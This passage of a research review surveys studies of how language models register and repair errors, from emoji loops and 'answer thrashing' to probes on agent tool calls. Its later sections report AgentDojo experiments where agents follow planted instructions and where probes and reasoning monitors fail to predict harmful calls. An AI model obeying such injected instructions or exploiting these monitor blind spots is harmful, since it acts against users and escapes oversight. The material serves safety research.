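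In 72 percent of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, as "fish" is to "starfish". Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25 percent, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100 percent, which leaves no cases where the model abandoned the right answer. If they counted only reversals away from wrong answers, the chance rate would be one third, which is still far below 72 percent.

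The study interprets the reversals as the model noticing and correcting an error. A simpler explanation is that the early passes respond to an obvious association and later passes bring in more information. The leading answer would then change without the network representing the first one as wrong. The study describes how the answer changes but includes no probe or intervention that could separate these explanations. In either case, the first answer never reaches the text, so a monitor that reads only the output would miss the reversal.

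### A symbol with no token

In 2025, people discovered that asking some chatbots for a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, could send them into a loop. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 producing one wrong emoji after another and contradicting itself, with lines such as "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all". GPT-5 eventually suggested combining existing emojis. Gemini and Meta AI correctly answered that there is no seahorse emoji.

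In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, Theia Vogel (2025) suggests two reasons why models respond as if a seahorse emoji exists. The training data may include posts by the many people who remember one, or models may generalise from the many other sea animals that do have emojis. Vogel uses the logit lens, another name for the middle-layer readout described earlier, to investigate the loop.

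Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes an explanation by Brian Huang of how the wrong symbol gets out. A model scores each token by comparing its final hidden state with a vector for that token. To write a seahorse emoji, it builds a hidden state that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". No token matches this combination, so the nearest one wins. The numbers below are invented, with a hidden state that has a strength of 1 for both "seahorse" and "emoji":

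| Candidate | "Seahorse" part | "Emoji" part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "seahorse" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Horse emoji | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fish emoji | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Seahorse emoji (doesn't exist) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The fish emoji has the highest score of the symbols that exist, so it is the most likely to appear. If this explanation is right, the model makes two mistakes at different times. The first, treating the seahorse emoji as real, comes from training, and there may be nothing in the network that contradicts it. The second, writing a fish, happens when the model converts its last hidden state into token scores. No later layer in that pass can compare the fish with the intended seahorse, so the earliest possible comparison is in the next forward pass, which reads the fish. The model can then write that the emoji is wrong, but its next attempt goes through the same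 output step and fails in the same way.

A detector outside the model might catch the problem earlier, since the hidden state doesn't match any token well. But a poor match could also occur in harmless text, and Huang's explanation includes no test of this.

Models can also get stuck in self-correction when the missing item is a fact. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long lists, such as every episode of a television series. The models often repeated one entry until they ran out of tokens. Editing a small number of internal components cut these loops from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs on new tests. With longer outputs, however, the remaining failures in the two larger models shifted towards what the researchers call doom looping, where a model spends thousands of tokens revising a fact that it can't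 recall. As with the seahorse, the model keeps rejecting its answers because it has nothing better to replace them with.

### Answer thrashing

In a rarer failure, a model works out the right answer, states that it will write it, and then writes a wrong one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this "answer thrashing". In one training transcript, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It repeatedly calculated the right answer, 24, but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", later attributed the error to a demon, and gave 48 as its final answer.

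During training, an incorrect answer key had rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic traced the wrong answer to an internal feature that promotes saying "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which describes hidden states in words, also gave 48 as the standard answer when applied to a token in the problem statement. Someone inspecting the model's internals could therefore have predicted the wrong answer before the model began to solve the problem. The feature helps cause the error, but there is no sign that it marks 48 as wrong, and the conflict appears only when the calculation gives 24.

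Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports the model's activity, averaged over 40 examples of thrashing, along directions in the hidden states that researchers associate with emotion words. Activity along the directions for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" spiked when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. Activity along the directions for "calm" and "content" did the opposite. The reaction therefore begins around the first wrong answer, but the description doesn't show whether it starts in the forward pass that chose the wrong token or the one that read it.

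Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, not only the training error in the triangle problem, because it also saw Mythos Preview thrash on variable names in code. This would explain why the model keeps failing after stating the error. A memorised sequence can make the wrong token likely every time the model reaches the same point, even if the model has just written that it intends to avoid it.

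Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01 percent of transcripts, and about 70 percent less often in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be about 0.03 percent. The Opus 4.6 card doesn't give a rate for thrashing, but it reports that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5 percent of training episodes, many of which involved no thrashing. Anthropic doesn't expect thrashing to be common in ordinary use. In most of the cases Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview, the model recovered and gave the right output, but occasionally the model gave up and returned something like an empty list.

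## Whether registering an error lets the model repair it

To repair a mistake, a model has to register that something is wrong, start revising, and produce something better. It can do any of these without the others.

In the earlier example of 27 + 48, a perfect detector would flag the wrong 6 whether it came from an unlucky draw or a dropped carry. Suppose a program then deletes the 6 and has the model write the digit again. After the unlucky draw, the model still gives the right digit, 7, a probability of 0.90, so the second attempt will probably be right. After the dropped carry, it gives 7 a probability of 0.08 and will probably write 6 again.

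### What revision can gain and lose

The effect of revision on accuracy depends on all three capacities:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r_wrong × f − a × r_right × s

Here a is the share of first answers that are right. The model revises a share r_wrong of its wrong answers and a share r_right of its right ones. A revision fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s. Information about errors lets a model revise wrong answers more often than right ones, while f depends on the quality of the new attempt. The numbers below are invented, with a = 0.6 and s = 0.1:

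| Behaviour | r_wrong | r_right | f | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely revises | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.2 points |
| Nearly always revises | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | +1.8 points |
| Revises mostly wrong answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +6.6 points |
| Same, with better new attempts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +21.0 points |

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested separately whether three older models could recognize their errors and whether they could correct them. Li gave each model 500 grade-school problems. For each wrong solution, Li asked the model whether the solution was correct and, in a separate test, asked the model to check and fix it.

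| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |

Claude corrected almost three times as many solutions as it recognised as wrong, probably because asking a model to check every step makes it solve the problem again. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of its errors but fixed few of them. That figure may overstate its ability to recognise errors, because the test contained only wrong solutions, and a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100 percent.

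### Four attempts to use an error signal

Yuan and colleagues made the most direct attempt to use a decodable error signal to repair errors. They trained their probe on one greedy solution to each of 100 competition problems and tested it on 200 others. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B was asked how much milk 52 cows give in a week. It computed the daily total correctly, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe's estimated probability of an error was 0.93.

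They then tried to use the signal in four ways. The table gives accuracy without and with each intervention. For the choice among 12 solutions, the baseline is a random choice.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering away from "error", best setting | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Asking the model to revise every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
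| Asking it to revise only wrong answers | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Replacing hidden states with those from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |

For steering, they changed each hidden state h during generation:

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's error direction, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the part of the hidden state that lies along this direction, and larger values reverse it. At α = 8, the reversed part is seven times its original size. The 3B model's accuracy then fell to 47 percent, while the 7B model reached its best result.

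At least one of the 12 solutions was right for about 90 percent of problems, so choosing well among them could have improved accuracy a lot. A majority vote scored 75 percent with both models, well above the probe's score.

The researchers used the answer key to request revisions only for wrong answers, but accuracy rose by just one point. The 3B model fixed about one in 40 of its wrong answers. The prompt told the model to correct any errors it found, without saying that there was one, so the result doesn't show whether the model approved its wrong answers or tried to fix them and failed.

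The last intervention, activation patching, copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at a problem that the model solved only some of the time. Mixing the copied states half and half with the new attempt's own states was even worse than replacing those states entirely, with accuracies of 0 and 7 percent.

### Diagnostic or causal?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. They compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. Their experiments show that the interventions they tested don't improve reasoning, but don't establish whether the model uses the signal for anything.

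The patching result is weak evidence either way. A hidden state also contains information about the current text and the next token, so a state copied from a different solution can garble the output regardless of the error signal's effect. Subtracting only the error direction on the same problems, which is a cleaner test, left the 3B model at 65 percent and raised the 7B model from 33 to 47 percent. The 7B percentages fit a sample of 15, so that gain may be only two extra successes.

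Steering away from "error" has a different problem, because it may suppress the signal without correcting the error. A natural way to test whether the model uses the signal to decide when to revise is to steer towards "error" and count the revisions. Yang and Jia did something similar with their belief direction, and retractions rose sharply.

Choosing among finished solutions doesn't test causation, because nothing inside the model changes. A signal that indicates errors without influencing what the model writes should be enough for this task. The probe's poor result suggests that much of what it detects is the problem's difficulty, which is the same for all 12 solutions.

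The same-problem comparison supports the same conclusion. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average scores of wrong and right solutions to the same problem differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below the headline 0.95. For the 14B model, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.54. In a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than right ones, but only 14 problems were usable and the difference could easily be due to chance.

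The first-step AUROC of 0.79 needs similar caution because it comes from 89 cases, with a 95 percent interval of 0.63 to 0.84. On those cases, the probe scored only 0.80 when it read the whole solution, and the claim that the first step contains 98 percent of the signal is based on that score, not on 0.95. A classifier that read only the words of the first step scored 0.59, so the hidden states probably contain information that the text doesn't show. A large part of that information could be about difficulty, as it was for the early probe that Bulut rebuilt.

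Unfinished solutions may also have inflated the headline figure, because a solution that stops mid-sentence is easy to recognise from its last hidden state. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33 percent of the training problems, compared with 53 percent for the 3B model. A much larger model should do better, so some of the "errors" probably came from the token limit of 512 or 1,024, or from a problem with reading the answers.

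### Patching between runs of the same prompt

Akarlar controlled for prompt difficulty by sampling Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times on each prompt and comparing the runs for that prompt. Right and wrong runs usually separated at the first generated token.

In the patching experiment, Akarlar paired a correct run with an incorrect run of the same prompt, copied the hidden state at one layer from one run into the other, and let the model continue. The copy was made in the forward pass that reads the first generated token. Akarlar ran three trials on each of eight prompts, for a total of 24 trials per layer in each direction.

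| Patch | Best layer | Average of 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong state into a right run, which then goes wrong | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Right state into a wrong run, which then goes right | 33.3% | 16.0% |

As controls, Akarlar patched wrong runs with a state from a correct run on a different prompt or a state from another wrong run. Each control produced a correct answer 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent when the prompt was resampled without a patch.

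Akarlar interprets wrong answers as an attractor, a region of hidden states that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The timing results seem to fit this interpretation. Patching corrected 29.2 percent of wrong runs at the first generated token but only 12.5 percent two tokens later, while corruption worked about equally well at every position. Correction also rose from 12.5 to 33.3 percent when Akarlar patched four tokens in a row instead of one. On this account, the window for correcting an error is short, and patching one token is rarely enough.

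With so few trials, the window could be noise. Three of the experiments include the same condition, a right state patched into layer 20 at the first token, with correction rates of 12.5, 20.8 and 29.2 percent. The rates vary about as much within this one condition as they do across the supposed window. The 33.3 percent peak is also the highest rate among 28 layers. If every layer had a true correction rate of 16 percent and the layers were independent, the highest observed rate would reach 33.3 percent more than half the time.

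The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. The model answers these prompts correctly in only about a tenth of fresh samples. If any patch disrupts a run and makes the model answer more or less afresh, most disrupted runs will end up wrong, whichever direction the patch was meant to push them. The controls can't rule this out because they cover only correction. Patching correct runs with an unrelated state would show how much of the corruption comes from disruption alone. The experiment also covers only one small model, so it can't show whether errors in larger models are equally hard to reverse.

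In earlier tests on this model, Akarlar removed a direction associated with hallucination from the hidden states during generation. The signal returned within two or three steps, and the model still hallucinated. This may be partly because the wrong words were still in the text and so were available to every later forward pass.

### When the model can erase its mistake

Most language models can't remove a word once they have written it, but a masked diffusion language model can. It starts with a row of blanks, called masks, and fills them in over many steps, using the whole row as context each time. A program can turn a filled position back into a mask and let the model predict it again.

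In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding an error is enough to fix it. They trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, to solve four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Each puzzle has one solution, so every wrong digit can be identified.

A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the digit the model put in a cell would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the model's own confidence. The probe used hidden states from the forward pass that first filled the cell, while the cell was still blank. Puzzle difficulty doesn't explain this kind of result, because a second probe separated wrong from right cells within the same puzzle with an average AUROC of 0.82.

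The model still mostly failed to repair its errors. When the researchers masked one wrong digit and kept everything else, the model gave the same wrong digit an average probability of 0.869. The average was 0.962 when they masked the digit 16 steps after the model had written it. They then used the solution to find and reopen every wrong cell in 77 failed puzzles, and the model repaired six of the puzzles. Reopening some of the reasoning as well raised this to 13, and using the solution to choose the best amount of reasoning to reopen for each puzzle raised it to 15.

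The wrong digit returns because the model predicts it from the surrounding text, which the same mistake helped to shape. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) shows this with one example sentence. Another diffusion model filled the gap in "I went to France and visited the ___ Tower" and gave "Eiffel" a probability of 0.97. The probability was still 0.82 when "France" was masked. When "Japan" replaced "France", the model predicted "Tokyo" at 0.91, which fits the altered sentence. So if "Japan" is the error, masking only "Tokyo" won't help.

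Erasing does work when the surrounding text is right. Yao examined 194 errors on Chinese elementary mathematics problems. In 155 of them, the reasoning reached the correct answer but the model garbled it at the end, for example by writing 188 instead of 18. Masking suspicious tokens and predicting them again repaired 92 of these, but errors in the reasoning only fell from 39 to 38.

Oh and colleagues therefore rewrite whole blocks of 32 tokens. After each block, a trained verifier, built from the model itself with small add-on weights, estimates whether the solution will end correctly. If the estimate is low, the model writes four alternatives, and the program keeps the highest-scoring of the five blocks, with ties going to the original. On grade-school mathematics, this raised accuracy from 68.7 to 78.8 percent. In 114 of the 154 problems it fixed, the program replaced the first block. Unlike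 a new first block, a later replacement inherits any mistake in how the model set up the problem.

The verifier also succeeded at the selection task, where Yuan and colleagues' probe had failed. Choosing among four complete solutions, it reached 82.2 percent, compared with 75.7 percent for a majority vote. Its training directly compared right and wrong solutions to the same question, which rewarded learning more than how difficult the question was. Information about errors can therefore improve answers without changing the model's hidden states, as long as the information distinguishes between attempts and the model can produce a better one.

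### Deleting a failed branch or keeping it

An ordinary reasoning model can write "wait" and abandon an approach, but the abandoned text stays in its context. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) tests whether this text makes the model less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet mark where each abandoned branch began. They cut each trace after an abandoned branch and sampled eight continuations, with the branch kept, deleted or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how many continuations reached the right answer.

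| Model | Branch | Kept | Summarised | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Deleting the branch improved results in all four comparisons, by 8 to 14 points. The model had already written that it was abandoning the branch, so the failed attempt was still hurting its performance after it decided to revise.

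Part of the gain may come from how the researchers chose the traces. All of them ended in a wrong answer, so any long stretch has a fair chance of containing whatever caused the failure, and deleting it gives the model another try from an earlier point. A comparison with deleting equally long stretches of ordinary reasoning would show how much of the gain is specific to failed branches.

Deleting a failed branch also deletes the information that it failed. With greedy decoding, the restored text leads to exactly the same next step, so the model repeats its mistake indefinitely. With random sampling, a model that takes the bad branch 80 percent of the time still does so 80 percent of the time after each deletion, so five independent attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

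Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, try to avoid both problems. They train small models to write a command that returns to an earlier step. The surrounding program then deletes everything after that step and inserts a short note with the reason for the failure and the first and last steps of the failed branch. On small Sudoku puzzles, models trained with these notes solved noticeably more than models trained with plain deletion.

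This doesn't contradict the results for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, where deletion did slightly better than a summary. Beresnev and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles where an exact checker supplies the reason for each failure. A reliable reason is worth keeping, and a small model may be more likely to repeat a mistake without one. In both studies, a short record of the failure did better than the option the researchers expected to cause trouble, which was keeping the full failed branch for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and keeping no record for the 4-billion-parameter model.

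The experiments also show that returning to an earlier step more often, or choosing better where to return, does not necessarily help a model solve more problems. On a planning task with stacked blocks, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 114 return commands per problem and solved none of them. After training on both successful and failed attempts, it wrote an average of 4.5 per problem and solved 50 percent, compared with 29 percent for a model trained only on correct solutions. In the Sudoku experiments, extra training on failed branches made the models better at choosing where to return, but they usually solved fewer puzzles.

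Keeping existing reasoning is sometimes better than deleting as much as possible. Bulut compared continuing from a long reasoning trace with starting the problem again, allowing the same total number of tokens for both. Continuing did better in all nine cases where an exact comparison was possible. The model was already likely to succeed from these traces, so restarting would have discarded useful work.

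### Why steering increases revision without improving it

Some interventions on hidden states do change whether a model revises. Steering belief makes models retract their answers, inserting low confidence makes them reconsider, and steering towards low value makes them backtrack. These results are compatible with the failed interventions of Yuan and colleagues, who measured accuracy. The successful interventions raise r_wrong and r_right in the formula above, often together, but accuracy also depends on whether the new attempt is better. More revision can still fix some wrong answers, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds even if it was no more likely to be correct than the first.

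*ReflCtrl* (2025) identified a direction that distinguishes reasoning steps where the model rechecks its work from other steps, and steered against it at the start of each step. This cut the number of reasoning tokens by up to 43.2 percent while preserving accuracy, which means much of the rechecking can't have been fixing errors.

Training on examples of successful correction doesn't necessarily improve correction either. *First Try Matters* (2025) describes an experiment with two traces for each of 6,000 mathematics problems, one in which the model corrected a wrong answer and one in which it only confirmed right ones. The researchers fine-tuned two models on different mixtures of these traces. The gains came mainly from more accurate first answers, and the models became little more likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

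New attempts also tend to repeat old mistakes. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models reflected on failed answers to an open-ended task and tried again. Their pass rates rose, but 85 percent of the 567 attempts repeated the original type of failure, more than chance would produce. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares models with people who revised their answers under the same conditions. On tasks with objective answers, the models' revisions added almost no information about the right answer, while people's revisions added some. The study describes a model's revision as generating a new answer conditioned on the old one.

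If a revision is mostly a new sample, its success depends on how likely the model is to produce the right answer from where the revision begins. For more than half of the wrong traces that Subhnil and colleagues studied, that chance was already close to zero before the model wrote anything, so detecting the error or backtracking would have helped little. For the others, backtracking to before the unrecoverable step could help.

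*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tests this kind of return. The model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts, identifies the first bad one and samples a new path from there. Accuracy rose by 20 to 40 percent over ordinary reasoning when an outside checker identified the wrong answers. The gain was smaller when the model judged its own answers, but correction still helped more than it harmed.

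## Signals before an agent acts

A model can return to an earlier step of a Sudoku puzzle by revising its text, but an agent can't undo an action by deleting the text that requested it. Before an agent acts, researchers can decode from its hidden states whether it will use a tool, whether it needs one, and roughly how risky the next call is. But many of these signals may reflect the agent's situation rather than the particular action it is about to take.

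### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside a program that gives it tools. At each step, the model reads its context, which holds the user's request and everything that has happened so far. It may write some reasoning, and then it writes either a reply or a tool call, such as a command to delete a file. The program executes the call and adds the result to the context for the next step.

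Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old backups, and the agent is about to delete the newest one by mistake. A probe could read hidden states at several points before the file disappears:

| Reading point | What the hidden states can reflect |
|---|---|
| Last token of the context | The request and the list of files |
| During the reasoning | The plan so far, such as sorting the files by date |
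| Last token before the call | The whole plan, including a wrong sort order |
| Last token of the finished call | The name of the file that the call will delete |

If the model writes no reasoning, the first and third rows refer to the same point. Even the last row comes before commitment, because the program hasn't executed the call yet. The detector in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) works at that last point. It reuses the computation that produced the call, so the program can still block the call.

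### Whether an agent will use a tool, and whether it needs one

An agent can make an error without taking any action, by answering from memory when it should have looked something up. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared when models need a tool with when they use one. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as needed if the model failed even once. Then they offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call. The table shows how often four small models called the calculator on 4,000 arithmetic problems. A mismatch is either a missing call or an unneeded one.

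| Model | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatches, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

The smallest model used the calculator more often when it didn't need it. On 817 factual questions, the mismatch was 30.8 to 41.8 percent.

Cheng and colleagues then trained two linear probes on hidden states near the end of the question, one to predict whether the model needed a tool and the other to predict whether it would use one. The probe for use worked at most layers and positions. This is expected at the last token, where the hidden state determines whether the next token opens a tool call. The probe for need worked on arithmetic but less well on factual questions, whose wording gives little sign of how hard they are.

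The directions for tool need and tool use were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token. In most mismatches, the need probe was right and the model's action was wrong. Cheng and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap, in which the model registers that it needs a tool but doesn't call one.

This interpretation assumes that the probe's output is the model's own belief, but the researchers trained the probe on the correct labels, so it may use information that the model never uses to judge its own ability, such as the number of digits in a sum. The perpendicular directions may also add no evidence beyond the mismatch itself, because two properties that rarely go together tend to have unrelated directions.

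They also used the need probe to control the model, forcing a tool call when it predicted need and blocking one otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent. However, Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on only about 14 percent of its problems, so never calling it would have given a mismatch of about 14 percent. The probe adds much more for Llama-3.1-8B, where the mismatch fell from 37.8 to 14.8 percent and never calling the calculator would have given about 41 percent.

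Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a similar signal in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probe read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model would fail without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.96 within the easy, medium and hard groups, so the probe was not only separating easy tasks, such as 12 + 7, from hard ones, such as arithmetic with trillions. Each group mixes 15 kinds of task, so the probe may partly be recognising kinds that the model always fails, such as questions about fictional entities.

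When the researchers started the model's reply with a sentence based on the probe's prediction, tool calls fell by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 points. Asking the model to reason about whether it needed a tool worked far worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5 to 31.2 percent because it described calls it would make but never wrote a valid one, even though the probe could decode when it needed a tool.

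### How risky the next call is

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict whether a tool was needed and how risky the next call was. They used GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and averaged hidden states over the last 32 tokens before each action. A sparse autoencoder, which is closely related to the crosscoder described earlier, converted these averages into learned features that served as the probes' inputs.

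Low-risk calls mostly look something up, and medium-risk calls create or change something within limits. High-risk calls log in, send messages to outsiders or run dangerous commands. These are the results for GPT-OSS on 987 new calls:

| Actual risk | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 | 876 |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 | 42 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 49 | 69 |

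Recall is the share of high-risk calls that the probe catches, and precision is the share of its high-risk alarms that are correct:

recall = 49 / (17 + 3 + 49) = 49/69 = 71%

precision = 49 / (18 + 2 + 49) = 49/69 = 71%

Recall and precision are equal only because the number of alarms the probe raised happened to match the number of high-risk calls. It rated 17 of the 69 high-risk calls, a quarter, as low risk. Its overall accuracy was 90.3 percent, only slightly above the 88.8 percent it would have scored by always answering "low". For Gemma, recall was 69 percent (61 of 89) and precision was 67 percent (61 of 91).

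A bigger problem with using this probe as an error alarm is that its labels describe the next call recorded in the dataset, not the call that GPT-OSS or Gemma would have made. Tatsat and Shater also assigned the risk levels by keyword, and several of the probe's strongest features concern passwords and logins. A conversation about passwords often leads to a login, so the probe can score well by recognising the topic. In the backup example, deleting the oldest file and deleting the newest are the same kind of call, so nothing in the probe's training teaches it to distinguish them.

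The tool-need probe was right 75 percent of the time for GPT-OSS and 71 percent for Gemma. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS skipped 34 percent of the calls it should have made. The probe flagged about 75 percent of those, compared with 74 percent of all steps that needed a tool in the main test. The need for a tool was therefore about as detectable when the model skipped the call as it was in general, which fits the results of Cheng and colleagues.

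### Detecting an attack or predicting the action

Agents read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and some of these contain planted instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. An agent that follows such an instruction has made an error by the user's standard, and developers would like to detect the error before the agent acts.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) shows how a monitor can seem to predict an agent's harmful action without doing so. In the paper, exposure means that the agent has read a planted instruction, and commitment means that it goes on to write the harmful call. Qwen2.5-7B worked on simulated office tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. In 40 cases there was no attack, in 99 the agent ignored an attack, and in 141 it wrote the harmful call.

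Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 harmful cases from the other 139. It flagged all 141 harmful cases before the call, but it also flagged all 99 cases where the agent ignored the attack and 18 of the 40 cases with no attack.

Every harmful case contains an attack, but only 99 of the other 139 do, so learning to spot attacks improves the score. A detector that could do nothing else would beat the 40 clean cases every time and tie with the 99 attacked ones:

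AUROC = (40 × 1 + 99 × 0.5) / 139 = 0.64

Sinha therefore varies both what the probe trains on and what the test measures. The probe trains on either the mixed set or the attacked cases alone. Comparing ignored attacks with clean cases tests whether the probe detects an attack. Comparing harmful cases with ignored attacks tests whether it predicts the action, since both groups contain an attack. The table gives the probe's AUROCs for three models, alongside those of a classifier that sees only the visible text.

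| Model | Mixed training: detects attack | Mixed training: predicts action | Attacked cases only: predicts action | Text classifier, attacked cases only: predicts action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.921 |

When trained on a mixed set of cases, the Qwen probe detects attacks perfectly but barely predicts the action, while the Mistral probe predicts the action fairly well but ranks attacked cases below clean ones. What a probe learns from a mixed set therefore depends on the model and the mix of cases.

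Qwen's score rose from 0.672 to 0.853 after Sinha improved the training set and switched to a stronger kind of probe. With the original kind of probe, the better training set raised the score to 0.763. The text classifier did as well as the hidden states, so there is little sign that the hidden states hold information about the coming action beyond what is in the text. In a stricter test on user tasks absent from training, the hidden states did slightly better than the text classifier for Qwen (0.795 against 0.780), better by a wider margin for Mistral (0.856 against 0.806), and equally well for OLMo.

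Qwen predicted its own actions poorly. It detected the attacks almost perfectly, but when Sinha asked how likely it was to comply, its estimates had an AUROC of only 0.615.

A probe that detects the agent's situation has a similar problem to one that detects a question's difficulty. Training on attacked cases removes one version of the problem, but it still compares different tasks, so the probe may have learned which tasks leave the agent vulnerable. Testing whether a signal is specific to a particular run requires several runs from the same situation, and Sinha ran each case only once, with greedy decoding.

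### When the decision forms

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, ran that test. They replayed AgentDojo tasks up to the moment when the agent first read a planted instruction, then sampled the rest several times. If p(s) is the share of runs from situation s in which the agent follows the instruction, and p̄ is the overall share, then

V = variance of p(s) across situations / (p̄ × (1 − p̄))

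V is the share of the variance in outcomes that the situation already determines. It is 1 if the agent always complies in some situations and never in the others, and 0 if the agent is equally likely to comply in every situation. If the agent complied 20 percent of the time in half the situations and 80 percent in the other half, V would be 0.09/0.25, or 0.36.

For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, V was 0.91, so the outcome was mostly settled once the agent had read the instruction. This may help explain why Sinha could predict actions two steps ahead, since those agents had little room to reason before each call. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's V fell to 0.62. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a V of 0.52 even without reasoning, and SmolLM3-3B had a V of 0.25 with or without it.

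To find out when the rest of the decision forms, the researchers cut the reasoning short at several points and sampled four continuations from each. On banking tasks, the share of the variation already settled was 0.66 before the reasoning began. It rose to 0.78 after 30 percent of the reasoning, 0.84 after half and 0.87 after 70 percent. So the reasoning helps to determine the action, and for a period a harmful call is likely but not yet certain.

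Hidden-state probes didn't predict the decision earlier than a word-based classifier did. In the first fifth of the reasoning, the probes' AUROC minus the classifier's ranged from −0.07 to +0.03, and no difference was statistically significant. These scores compare only runs from the same situation.

Predicting an agent's actions from its reasoning text is also hard. After 30 percent of the reasoning on banking tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.52, while an ideal monitor could have scored at least 0.78, judging by the continuations. Most runs that complied with the planted instruction mentioned it early, but so did nearly half of those that resisted, so an early mention is weak evidence of what the agent will do. In one run, the instruction was to change a password. The first half of the reasoning discussed an old bill and an unclear request without mentioning a password, but the agent then changed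 it in that run and in all four continuations. All six monitors that read the reasoning rated this run as almost certainly safe.

### Settled is not the same as wrong

An agent can also go wrong with no attacker involved, by fixing on a bad interpretation early and following it through every later call. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in Llama-3.1-70B as it searched for answers to 100 questions (from a benchmark called HotpotQA). They ran each question ten times and compared the hidden states at the end of the fourth step:

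similarity = average of cos(h_i, h_j) over all pairs of runs i and j

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two hidden states. Mehta and Datta call a high value "representational commitment". A high value shows only that the runs have come to resemble one another, so it isn't commitment in the earlier sense.

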